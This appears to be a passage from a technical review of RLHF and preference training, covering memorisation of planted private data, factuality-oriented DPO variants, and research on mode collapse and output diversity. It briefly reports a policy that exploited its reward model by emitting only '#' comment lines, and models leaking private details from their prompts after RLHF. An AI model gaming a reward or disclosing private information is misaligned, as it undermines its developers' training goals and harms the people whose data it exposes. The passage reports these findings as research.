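Preference data often contains text that developers don't want a model to repeat, such as users' private documents or code. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, studied whether such text can pass through each stage of RLHF. They mainly used Gemini Nano-1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, to complete Python code.

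Pappu and colleagues planted 6,554 synthetic programs about cryptography. Of these, 2,992 opened a file. In about half of those, they replaced the file's location with one of 100 invented paths that looked private, such as one containing the name Megan Collins. They labelled the programs with private-looking paths as good and the rest of the 2,992 as bad, to encourage the reward model to favour such paths. In the remaining 3,562 programs, the target was a randomly chosen line of code, and all were labelled good.

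To test recall, they gave a model the code before the target and let it write up to 64 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. They counted a completion as copied if its edit distance from the target (the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or change) was at most 10% of the text's length, so a 40-character line could differ by four characters. They also required that a control model that had never seen the planted programs did not produce a similar match, because otherwise closing a bracket correctly could look like memorisation. For the same reason, they excluded targets that were shorter than ten tokens or closely resembled the prompt.

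The stage at which the model met the data made a large difference. The table shows how many targets the final model copied.

| How the planted programs entered training | Lines of code | Private-looking paths |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Through the reward model, followed by reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

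The reward model had clearly learned its training data, since it gave high scores to programs with private-looking paths and low scores to the others. But a policy receives only a score for the text it generates. This policy was given the planted prompts during reinforcement learning, but never the targets.

To see how little a score can transmit, suppose the starting model would write a particular path once in 10²⁰ attempts, and the reward model scores it 2 points above the alternatives. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy makes the path about 500 million times more likely, but its probability is still only about one in 200 billion. At β = 0.005, the optimal policy would write the path almost every time. In practice, however, reinforcement learning can only strengthen text that the policy generates during training, and it would never generate this path.

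Pappu and colleagues' experiments with a weak KL penalty fit this explanation. At β = 0.005, the policy collapsed and wrote only "#", the sign that begins a comment in Python, instead of copying the planted lines. Comments made up 40–50% of the lines and all the examples were labelled good, so the reward model had probably learned to give comments high scores, which the policy then exploited. When they trained a reward model only on the programs with file paths and used the same weak penalty, they still found no clear case of copying.

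IPO is a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of widening it without limit. It trains directly on the text of the preference data, so it has no such barrier. It led to about as much copying of code lines as direct fine-tuning, though the comparison with RLHF isn't exact because the IPO models were from the Gemma family and not Gemini Nano-1. But IPO produced hardly any copying of the file paths, so training directly on preferences does not always lead to memorisation.

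Text that a model memorises before reinforcement learning is a greater concern. In a separate run, the model had memorised 319 of the planted lines during fine-tuning, and 43% to 47% of these remained memorised after reinforcement learning at every penalty strength (β). The penalty strength had a much larger effect on the private-looking paths. The fine-tuned model wrote them in 54.8% of completions. After reinforcement learning, the rate was still 54.8% at β = 0.5, but 46.8% at β = 0.1 and 12.6% at β = 0.005.

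Pappu and colleagues summarise this as memorised examples mostly remaining memorised. That is true of the paths at the two stronger penalties, but slightly more than half of the lines of code disappeared. The penalty that preserves a model's useful knowledge therefore also preserves text that developers would rather remove. Weakening the penalty is a poor way to delete private data, as the collapse into "#" shows.

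The prompts used in reinforcement learning were a smaller risk. The policy could complete fewer than 0.5% of them, even after 70 passes and with the weakest penalty. The rate stayed below 1% in further tests with the larger Gemini Pro and with ordinary text.

### Repeating private details from the prompt

Li and colleagues report that privacy leaks rose by an average of 12% after PPO or DPO. This doesn't contradict the findings above, because their test measures leaks from the prompt, not from training data. The prompt lists several people with their phone numbers or other personal details and says that this information is private. The user then asks for one of the details, and a model that gives it fails the test.

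The increase in leaks from the prompt came mostly from PPO and DPO, whereas the loss of truthfulness came mostly from SFT. Li and colleagues suggest that training on comparisons of helpfulness made the models more likely to do what the user had just asked. On this view, RLHF changed which of two conflicting instructions a model followed. A model can therefore leak more from its prompt while copying almost nothing from its training data, so developers need to test for the two risks separately.

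### Preference data that rewards facts

If preference data favours invented claims, one remedy is to create pairs in which the more factual answer is preferred. FLAME does this for requests that ask for facts. In the SFT stage, it replaces human-written answers to these requests with the pretrained model's own answers, which are less likely to contain facts unfamiliar to the model. It then runs DPO with additional pairs that rank answers by how well retrieved documents support their claims.

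With Llama 2 70B, FLAME raised the factual precision of biographies by 5.6 points over the usual SFT and DPO. Its answers to general instructions won 51.2% of comparisons with those of the standard model, so the gain in accuracy did not visibly reduce helpfulness. The result depends on the automatic checks, and a model can also raise its precision by making fewer claims.

Newer methods check every sentence of a model's reasoning, which would address the false claims that Atmakuru and Goyal found. Checking long responses this way takes a lot of compute, and the checker also makes mistakes. It is also unclear how to treat a false claim that the model later corrects. Penalising it could discourage the trial and error that helps with mathematics, but leaving it unpenalised allows the model to learn the false claim.

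*Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) addresses a different flaw in factual preference pairs. Developers can easily build such pairs by using a reference answer as the chosen one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. But if the model already answers most of the questions correctly, many of the rejected answers are true. For example, a model might answer a question about when a treaty was signed with a full sentence containing the correct year, while the reference answer gives only the year. DPO then makes the correct sentence less likely because of its style.

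Their method has a language model judge whether each rejected answer is factually wrong. If it is, training proceeds as usual. If the two answers differ only in style, the method swaps them, making the model's own answer the preferred one. It gives each swapped pair a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of pairs with a real factual error. If two of six pairs contain such an error, the weight is 0.5. The two ordinary pairs then push the model towards the reference style with a strength of 2, and the four swapped pairs push it back with 4 × 0.5 = 2. The pressure on style cancels, at least at the start of training, and the pressure to correct errors remains. The method uses no separate reward model.

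Yamamoto and Kawahara tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after further pretraining on text about the QuALITY articles. About two thirds of the pairs differed only in style. The table gives accuracy at the best checkpoint of each run on questions about the articles, asked without the articles in the prompt.

| Preference training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.2% |
| DPO, original settings | 52.8% |
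| DPO, lower learning rate | 56.5% |
| SamPO, which corrects for length | 57.3% |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.2% |

Some of DPO's damage came from too high a learning rate, and lowering the rate removed it. But no setting of plain DPO improved the model much, and correcting only for length achieved just part of the gain from style-debiased DPO. That gain is smaller than it appears in the table. Style-debiased DPO's accuracy was 58.0% at the end of training, and the best checkpoints from three runs with different random seeds averaged 58.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points.

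The difference was larger on a second test, AToKE, which covers facts that change over time, such as who held a post in a given year. The model has to learn the new fact and keep the old one. Further pretraining alone brought overall accuracy to 88.5%. Plain DPO lowered it to 73.8%, and accuracy on the new facts fell from 89.2% to 62.0%. Style-debiased DPO raised overall accuracy to 98.2%. In this dataset 85% of the pairs differed only in style, which would explain why plain DPO lowered accuracy so much.

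Yamamoto and Kawahara conclude that preference training changes how well a model retrieves facts it has already stored. The results fit that view, because plain DPO used the same reference answers and did not bring the same gain. But some of the gain could still come from learning new facts, since the preference pairs covered the same articles and facts as the tests.

Preference training reduced other abilities only slightly. Average scores on six general benchmarks fell by 7.1 points over the whole QuALITY procedure, but 6.3 of those points came from the further pretraining. Half of the preference data was general examples, which probably helped. With too much training, the model more often repeated itself until it reached the length limit, which happened in 2.8% of answers at the best checkpoint and 14% at the end. The AToKE results come from a single random seed, and a language model both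 sorted the training pairs and marked the AToKE answers.

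## Reddit summaries: less varied outputs and the mathematics behind them

Summarizing a Reddit post, unlike answering a factual question, can have many good results, and a user who asks for another summary wants a different one. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, studied how much of this variety remains after SFT, RLHF and best-of-n sampling.

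### Sixteen summaries of the same post

Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, Meta's 2023 model, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries and ran PPO against it with a KL penalty of β = 0.05. They also applied best-of-16 to the SFT model, using the same reward model.

To measure variety, they had the SFT and RLHF models write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They scored word variety by the share of distinct sequences of one to five words, corrected for length. For content, they turned each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far apart the embeddings were. For logical variety, they used another model to check whether sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied one another, and gave higher scores for more contradictions.

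Each score came in two versions. Per-input diversity compares the 16 summaries of one post, and across-input diversity compares single summaries of different posts.

The RLHF model's summaries of the same post varied much less in words and content than the SFT model's. The difference between the models was much smaller across different posts. Logical variety hardly changed in either case.

The LLaMA results appear only in charts, but Kirk and colleagues give exact scores for OPT, an older family of Meta models. The table shows the scores for the largest OPT model they tested, which has 6.7 billion parameters.

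| Measure | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Same post: words | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Same post: content | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Same post: logic | 0.06 | −1.54 |
| Different posts: words | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Different posts: content | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Different posts: logic | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Sixteen identical summaries would score about 1/16, or 0.06, for word variety, so this model wrote almost the same summary every time. Logical variety also fell sharply, so LLaMA's stable score is not a general rule. A lower score for logical variety may be an improvement, because two contradictory summaries of the same post can't both be right.

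Kirk and colleagues interpret LLaMA's small loss of variety across posts as mode collapse, a drift towards one style whatever the input. In the OPT experiments, the loss was smaller in larger models. RLHF lowered the smallest model's score for content variety across posts from 0.73 to 0.63 but left the largest model's unchanged.

Across posts, best-of-16's outputs were at least about as varied as SFT's in words and content. Selecting answers with a reward model therefore doesn't by itself cause LLaMA's loss of variety. However, best-of-16 is a milder form of optimisation than PPO. It adds a KL divergence of about 1.8 by the formula given earlier, while the chart of PPO's divergence uses a scale that runs to 15. PPO may have reduced variety more just because it changed the model more. Kirk and colleagues did not report best-of-16's variety for a single post.

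### Better answers to unfamiliar requests

RLHF made the summaries less varied but better. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with reference summaries for Reddit posts and for news articles, a kind of text the models had not been trained on. RLHF beat SFT on both, and best-of-16 beat RLHF. All three did worse on news than on Reddit posts, by similar amounts, so RLHF's lead on news comes more from summarising better in general than from adapting better to new material.

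A small human check makes the result for news less certain. On 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT model's summary 8% of the time. Human labellers preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time.

The evidence for adaptation is stronger in instruction following, where Kirk and colleagues tested existing LLaMA-7B models from the AlpacaFarm project. The hardest test used requests with several linked steps, such as summarising the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today. Performance fell much less on these requests with RLHF than with SFT.

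The same instruction-following models showed no meaningful difference in variety. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures, which suit outputs of about a sentence, work poorly on long answers. The RLHF models also wrote longer answers, which distorts the comparison. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2026), Janiak, Moska and colleagues later trained LLaMA-7B to follow instructions with PPO, DPO and two related methods. The overall diversity scores were again similar, but each score averages three measures, and the one based on embeddings did show some differences.

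Kirk and colleagues also tried to restore variety in the summaries with a stronger KL penalty, with β from 0.01 to 1. Per-input variety fell instead, and so did quality. This is strange, because a strong enough penalty should make the best policy almost identical to the SFT model, which was more varied. The runs with large penalties probably ended far from their optimum, but Kirk and colleagues do not explain why. Raising β may therefore not restore variety in practice, even when it should in theory.

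### How a 60–40 preference becomes 98–2

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, which the reference model gives equally often, and 60% of people prefer A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that fits these preferences exactly scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If s is the share of A in the policy's answers, the RLHF objective is, apart from a constant,

0.405 · s + β · H(s)

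where H(s) = −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s) is the entropy, which is highest when the two answers are equally common.

Each additional percentage point of A earns the same extra reward, however common A already is. Only the entropy term favours keeping B. The two effects balance where

log(s / (1 − s)) = 0.405 / β

so the odds of A against B are 1.5^(1/β).

| β | Odds of A against B | Share of A |
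|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98.3% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.97% |
| 0.01 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | almost 100% |

At β = 1, the policy reproduces the split in people's preferences. At β = 0.1, it gives the less popular answer about once in 59 attempts. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that, for two answers, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by p^(1/β), where p is the share of people who prefer that answer. They report that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1. The result also applies to DPO, which has the same optimum.

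The gain in quality is small compared with the loss of variety. At β = 0.1, the policy almost never produces B. People would prefer its answers to the reference model's 54.8% of the time, up from 50%.

This can happen even if the reward model has no errors. The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, but Kirk and colleagues' experiments with β show that this is not guaranteed.

It also leaves open whether the 40% is worth preserving. If those people have a different taste, a model that almost never gives their answer serves them badly. If they misread the answers or clicked carelessly, concentrating on A removes noise. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of Anthropic's comparisons, and that much of this disagreement is probably random.

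### Minority views, equal rewards and familiar wording

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, a 2024 paper by Jiancong Xiao and colleagues, calls the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse". It treats the reference model as a second source of bias. If 60% of people prefer A but the reference model gives it only 10% of the time, the optimal policy gives it just 14% of the time, even at β = 1.

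Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1, which makes an answer's probability proportional to exp(r). For A and B, this gives exactly 60% and 40%. The argument assumes that the reward model captures people's preferences correctly and that a model should reproduce them in proportion.

This target can work poorly for free text, where a huge number of bad answers are possible. Suppose there is one good answer and 1,000 bad ones, each scoring 3 points lower. Each bad answer is only 5% as likely as the good one, but together the bad answers have 98% of the probability. Xiao and colleagues therefore also propose a variant for natural language.

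Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues make a different argument in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025). If two answers earn the same reward, as two correct answers to a maths problem usually do, the optimal policy keeps them in their original proportions, as in the earlier four-sentence example. So if the reference model uses one correct method a thousand times as often as another, the optimal policy does too, at any β. GX-Chen and colleagues also show that reversing the direction of the KL penalty doesn't reliably solve the problem. Like the 60–40 calculation, their analysis assumes training reaches its optimum.

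They propose raising the rewards of rarer answers that score above a quality threshold. The increase is β times the difference in log probability between the rarer answer and a common, high-scoring one. If the reference model gives two equally good answers 90% and 10% of the time, and β is 0.1, the rarer one gains 0.1 × log 9, or 0.22 points. The optimal policy then gives both equally often. This method assumes that all answers above the threshold should be equally likely, so a threshold set too low would promote mediocre ones.

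*Verbalized Sampling*, a 2025 paper by Jiayi Zhang, Simon Yu and colleagues, attributes the loss of variety to the preference data. It argues that annotators tend to prefer familiar text even when another answer is just as good, a tendency it calls typicality bias. In its model, the learned reward equals true quality plus a · log π₀(y | x), where a is the strength of the bias and π₀(y | x), the reference model's probability, represents familiarity. For answers of equal quality, the optimal policy then raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + a/β.

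With a = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the power is 6, so a 60–40 split in the reference model becomes 92–8 even though the two answers are equally good. Without the bias, the split would stay at 60–40. The explanation depends on using a language model's probabilities to measure what people find familiar. But probable text may also be clearer or more fluent, and annotators may prefer it for that reason.

### Measuring variety as a user experiences it

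Counting distinct words can overstate variety, since two jokes with the same punchline may share few words. *NoveltyBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Yiming Zhang, Harshita Diddee and colleagues, therefore puts two answers in the same group if a user who had seen one would gain nothing from seeing the other. A model answers each prompt ten times, and a trained classifier groups the answers.

A second score combines novelty with quality. Each answer counts 0.8 times as much as the one before, because users lose patience, and repeats count for nothing. If every answer has a quality of 10, ten different answers score 10, while ten versions of the same answer score about 2.2. The 20 models in the study gave less varied answers than human writers, and larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones from the same family.

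*Artificial Hivemind*, another 2025 paper, by Liwei Jiang, Yuanjun Chai and colleagues, also compares models with one another. It uses about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users. When asked for a metaphor about time, models from different developers mostly described it as a river or a weaver. Switching to another chatbot may therefore give a user little extra variety. The paper also reports that reward models match human ratings less well when people disagree about an answer. In those cases, the 60–40 calculation predicts that training will suppress a minority taste.

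The similarity between models is a clue to the cause. If chance alone decided which answer won during training, models from different developers would end up with different common answers. Shared training text or similar preference data would better explain why they converge on the river. However, both benchmarks mainly test finished models, so their results cannot show whether RLHF caused the loss of variety.

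Prompting can recover part of the variety. *Verbalized Sampling* suggests asking a model for several answers together with the probability of each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as it was when the model was asked directly. This fits the survey experiments in which post-trained models described a population better than they imitated its members. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested other prompts on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Asking for several stories in one conversation made the instruction-tuned models' stories more varied, but still less varied than those of the pretrained versions.

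### Separating variety from closeness to the reference model

The KL penalty does two jobs at once:

−β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · H(π) + β · E[log π₀(y | x)]

The first term rewards variety, and the second rewards text that the reference model finds likely. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy term its own weight, α, and keep β for the other. They call the method Soft Preference Learning, and its optimal policy is proportional to

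π₀(y | x)^(β/α) · exp(r(x, y) / α)

In the 60–40 example with β = 0.1, α = 0.1 gives ordinary RLHF and a 98% share for A. The share falls to 88% at α = 0.2 and 60% at α = 1. A reference model that favours one answer still shifts the shares somewhat at α = 1, but much less than in ordinary RLHF at β = 1.

The ratio α/β works like a temperature for whole answers. Raising the temperature makes a model's less likely choices more common. Developers normally apply temperature token by token, which can change which answers are most likely, whereas a temperature for whole answers always preserves their order. Suppose a model begins 70% of its answers with "Yes" and 30% with "No". After "Yes" it gives one explanation 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and after "No" it always gives the same explanation. The most common full answer therefore has a probability of 42%, and the "No" answer has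 30%. At a token-level temperature of 2, these become 33% and 40%, so the "No" answer becomes the most common.

Slocum and colleagues tested a DPO version of the method, which needs no separate reward model, on Mistral-7B-Instruct. When they asked the ordinary DPO model for stories about a doctor and a relative, it kept naming the doctor Amelia. Raising the token-level temperature to 1.4 produced more names but also strings of nonsense. Soft Preference Learning with α/β = 2 varied the names and relationships with much less damage to the text.

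They compared the methods on nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. Soft Preference Learning had a better trade-off than DPO with token-level temperature on all nine, and it beat every sampling method they tried on six of them. Quality still fell as they raised α, although the text did not become mostly nonsense.

Variety also helped with hard math problems when the model could try many times. On the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 attempts each, the method solved 10% more than DPO at its normal temperature and 4% more than DPO at a higher temperature. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where one good attempt is usually enough.

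The method also improved calibration on multiple-choice questions. DPO made the model's confidence less reliable than it was after SFT, as expected from the 60–40 calculation. Models with α somewhat larger than β were better calibrated than the SFT model and had similar accuracy to the DPO model.

### Counting how often each answer appears

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the training process itself. Their analysis concerns reward maximisation and does not need a learned reward model. In a simplified policy with one adjustable number per answer, the log odds of answer i against answer j change at the rate

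pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, or how far its reward exceeds the policy's average.

Suppose a policy gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time and wrong answers 60% of the time. Correct answers earn 1 point and wrong answers earn 0, so the average reward is 0.4 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.6. Although the two are equally good, training reinforces the first more often because the policy produces it more often. The log odds of the first against the second therefore grow at a rate of 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.12.

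GX-Chen and colleagues show that, with a KL penalty, equally rewarded answers keep their original proportions at the optimum. The rate above also no longer describes the whole update. Even without a penalty, the drift in this example slows as wrong answers disappear, because the advantage of the correct ones shrinks towards zero. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that collapse is inevitable and that a KL penalty merely opposes it. Their argument is most relevant to runs with little or no KL penalty, which are common with verifiable rewards.

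Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by the share of sampled answers that match it. If 12 of 16 sampled answers are the same correct one, each gets 16/12, or 1.33 points. A correct answer that appears once would get 16, but a cap keeps such rewards from destabilising training. With the cap that worked best for groups of 16, it gets 5.

They added this to GRPO and tested it on puzzles with several valid solutions, using a program to check the answers. The table shows the share of valid solutions that the trained models found.

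| Puzzle | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams that fit the data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D shapes that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules that fit observed traits | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The gains are large, but applying the method to ordinary writing would be difficult. Two essays are rarely identical, so every essay in a group would count as unique and receive the same scaling. A developer would first need to sort essays by the point they make. Sinha and colleagues also say the method does not work directly with PPO when PPO uses a learned estimate of future reward, as it usually does in RLHF.

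Its ideal policy could also lower quality, because it chooses each answer with probability proportional to that answer's reward. If one excellent answer earns 1 point and 100 mediocre answers earn 0.5 each, the policy gives the excellent one only about 2% of the time. This matters less when a checker gives wrong answers a reward of zero.

### Choosing rare answers and numbering roles

Diverse Preference Optimisation (DivPO), a 2025 method by Jack Lanchantin and colleagues, changes how preference pairs are chosen but keeps the DPO loss. It samples several answers to a prompt, scores them and sorts them into high-quality and low-quality groups. It then picks the rarest high-quality answer as preferred and the most common low-quality answer as rejected. For example, if a prompt asks for a character's name and most of the good answers are Emma but one is Tomasz, DivPO picks Tomasz as the preferred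 answer.

MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), instead trains one model to play six roles. The system prompt is only "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on. The model answers each user prompt once in every role, and each answer gets a diversity reward based on its distance from the most similar of the other five. A learned reward model also scores quality, and GRPO updates the policy with a KL penalty. After training, a developer can leave out the role to get an ordinary answer or use several roles to get a varied set.

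Only answers above a quality threshold earn the diversity reward. The reward model scores five answers from the original model, and the threshold is the lowest score plus a fraction of the distance between the average and the highest. If the scores were 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and the fraction one half, the threshold would be 3, below the original model's average of 4. The rule can therefore reward variety in answers that are somewhat worse than usual.

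The table compares the methods on Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning before the answer. Diversity is the average distance between answers, and quality is each benchmark's own score. On HypoBench, the model writes scientific hypotheses. The last column is average accuracy on seven general tests without roles.

| Model | NoveltyBench: diversity; quality | HypoBench: diversity; quality | General accuracy |
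|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning: original | 0.22; 4.58 | 0.14; 4.03 | 62.9% |
| DivPO | 0.38; 4.87 | 0.20; 3.89 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.47; 5.47 | 0.55; 3.80 | 73.2% |
| With reasoning: original | 0.26; 4.90 | 0.16; 3.93 | 75.8% |
| DivPO | 0.33; 5.06 | 0.16; 3.89 | 71.7% |
| MoDA | 0.80; 3.39 | 0.88; 3.71 | 76.8% |

Without reasoning, MoDA increased both variety and quality on NoveltyBench. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, it named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original model. With reasoning, variety rose much further but quality fell by about a third. On a fourth benchmark, where the task is to suggest ideas for scientific papers, MoDA without reasoning scored lower on quality (3.96 against 4.25) and was hardly more varied.

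The 10-point gain in general accuracy probably overstates what the model learned. More than 80% of the gain comes from TruthfulQA and HellaSwag. The original model scored only 22% on TruthfulQA without reasoning but 65% with it, so it already knew many of the answers. Training may mostly have changed how it responded to the test.

The quality threshold matters. When *Forty Shades of Blue* removed the quality rewards and trained only for diversity, the answers became more varied than MoDA's, but accuracy collapsed when the model used its roles. Training with only the quality reward made answers less varied than those the original model gave with the role prompts added.

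### Keeping the variety of pretraining

Springer and colleagues address a loss of variety that occurs during SFT, before training uses any reward. They argue that SFT teaches a model both how to answer and what to write about, although developers may want only the first. Fine-tuning data usually covers fewer subjects than pretraining data, and the model adopts that narrower range.

Their method adds short labels to the pretraining text that give details such as a passage's topic, location and characters. During SFT, each answer has labels too, but the loss excludes them, so the model learns to write an answer that fits its labels without learning which labels to choose. When a user asks for a story, the model generates labels from the range it learned in pretraining, then writes a story to match.

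Springer and colleagues trained models with up to 2.5 billion parameters and asked them for stories beginning "Once upon a time". They used another model to identify features such as each story's setting, genre and main character, then calculated how varied these were. At the largest size, the pretrained model scored 8.56, the model with ordinary SFT 6.88 and the model with labels 8.30, so the labels prevented about 85% of the loss of variety. Average accuracy on nine reasoning and knowledge tests was almost the same, at 62.3% with labels and 62.4% without.

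A controlled test supports their explanation. When they restricted the SFT data to stories on fewer topics, the ordinary model's stories narrowed much more than those of the model with labels.

None of these models went through RLHF, so the experiments do not show whether the labels would keep their variety under a reward that favours particular topics. Developers also can't add the method to an existing model at the SFT stage. Without labels in the pretraining text, the same fine-tuning produced stories only slightly more varied than ordinary SFT did.

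## Olmo 3: which training stage removes variety

Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with the SFT model it started from, so their experiments on Reddit posts could not show how much variety SFT had already removed. Measuring that requires a saved copy of the model, or checkpoint, from after every training stage, and few developers publish these. The Allen Institute for AI published them for Olmo 3, a family of open models from late 2025. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows variety across 13 of these checkpoints, from the pretrained model to the finished ones.

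### Three routes from one pretrained model

All the checkpoints have 7 billion parameters. One is the pretrained model, and the other 12 belong to three lineages that descend from it.

The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, lists prompts about mathematics, code, science, safety and everyday chat, in many languages. But two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the answers. The developers then used DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning.

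The Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT, not from the pretrained model. It used 2.2 million examples without written reasoning, with answers from a wider range of models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The Instruct models then went through DPO on about 260,000 pairs and the same kind of reinforcement learning.

The developers trained the six RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, without SFT or DPO. They made separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction-following and general tasks, and trained two of the six for longer.

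According to Karouzos and colleagues, the reinforcement learning used a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. Neither this stage nor DPO uses a separate learned reward model, so the comparison can show how much variety disappears without one, but not how much more such a model would remove.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. They discarded the written reasoning and compared only the final answers. Their main score is the average distance between the answers' embeddings, much like Kirk and colleagues' measure of content. They also estimated the effective number of different answers, which is 1 if all 16 are identical and 16 if they have nothing in common.

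### The loss at each stage

The table gives average changes in the main score, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The Think lineage lost nearly all of this variety during SFT, before any preference or reward training. In the Instruct lineage, SFT restored variety, raising the share left from 38% to 62%. The Instruct figure of 38% for SFT is the share still missing after that stage. SFT can therefore increase or reduce variety, depending on the data and the model it starts from.

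DPO removed much more variety from the Instruct lineage than from Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had little variety left to remove. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two lineages also used different preference data.

The effect of reinforcement learning is less certain than the averages suggest, because more than half of Instruct's 5% loss comes from one benchmark, the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Variety on GSM8K rose by 21 points during DPO, then fell by 37 during reinforcement learning. Without GSM8K, the average loss would be about 2%.

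RL-Zero's 93% is also hard to interpret, because most of these models had learned little, and a model that hardly changes will stay varied. The pretrained model solved 56% of GSM8K problems on its first attempt, the RL-Zero models between 50% and 61%, and the finished Think model 93%. The version that trained longer on code is a better test, because it solved 66.5% of the Python problems in HumanEval, up from 1.6%. Its answers to those problems were about as varied overall as the pretrained model's, but its correct solutions differed less from one another.

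Variety and other abilities changed at different stages. *Olmo 3* gives these scores for the 7-billion-parameter Think model.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

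DPO slightly lowered both constraint-following scores but raised the factual score. Reinforcement learning raised both constraint-following scores by more than 12 points, while average variety rose slightly. A reward can therefore improve constraint following without reducing variety, at least when SFT has already removed most of the variety.

Too much training on the same reward can still reduce general quality. The developers extended reinforcement learning of their 32-billion-parameter Think model from 750 steps to 2,300. Its IFBench score rose from 47.6 to 68.1, but its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 74.2 to 69.1. Pyatkin and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they trained Tülu 3 on constraints alone.

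### Removing errors or narrowing good answers

A model can lose variety by making fewer mistakes. Suppose a model attempts a maths problem ten times. Two attempts reach the correct answer with algebra, two reach it by trial and error, and six fail in six different ways, so there are eight kinds of attempt. After training, all ten are correct, with five using each method. Only two kinds remain, but only the errors have gone. If all ten had used algebra, a valid method would have disappeared too.

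Karouzos and colleagues separate these effects on six tasks with checkable answers. They calculate the average distance between all 16 answers, then between the correct ones alone. If both averages fall by the same amount, training has made the correct answers less varied, but if only the first falls, it has removed errors.

| Model | IFEval: all answers; correct answers | MBPP: all answers; correct answers |
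|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.349; 0.333 | 0.291; 0.196 |
| Think | 0.196; 0.187 | 0.089; 0.064 |
| Instruct | 0.154; 0.155 | 0.069; 0.058 |

On IFEval, Think's variety score fell by 0.153 for all answers and by 0.146 for correct answers. Narrowing among correct answers therefore accounts for about 95% of Think's loss, and for 91% of Instruct's. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the shares are 65% for Think and 62% for Instruct.

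Karouzos and colleagues state different shares in their text, 83.4% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP. The MBPP figure may be a mistake, because 38% is the share of Instruct's loss that comes from removing errors. By either set of figures, real narrowing explains more of the loss on IFEval than on MBPP.

The division is only approximate. A problem needs at least two correct answers to count toward the second score, and the pretrained model got only 19% of its MBPP attempts right, compared with Think's 44%. The pretrained model's score therefore probably reflects fewer and easier problems. Some of the "real" narrowing on IFEval could also be the removal of poor answers that passed the checker because they met the constraints.

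If a model's answers have really narrowed, asking it several times helps less. The finished Instruct model solved 37.8% of MBPP problems on one attempt, compared with 23.9% for the pretrained model. When each model had 16 attempts per problem, Instruct solved 53.2% at least once and the pretrained model solved 54.0%. Post-training made success more reliable but didn't widen the range of problems the model could solve.

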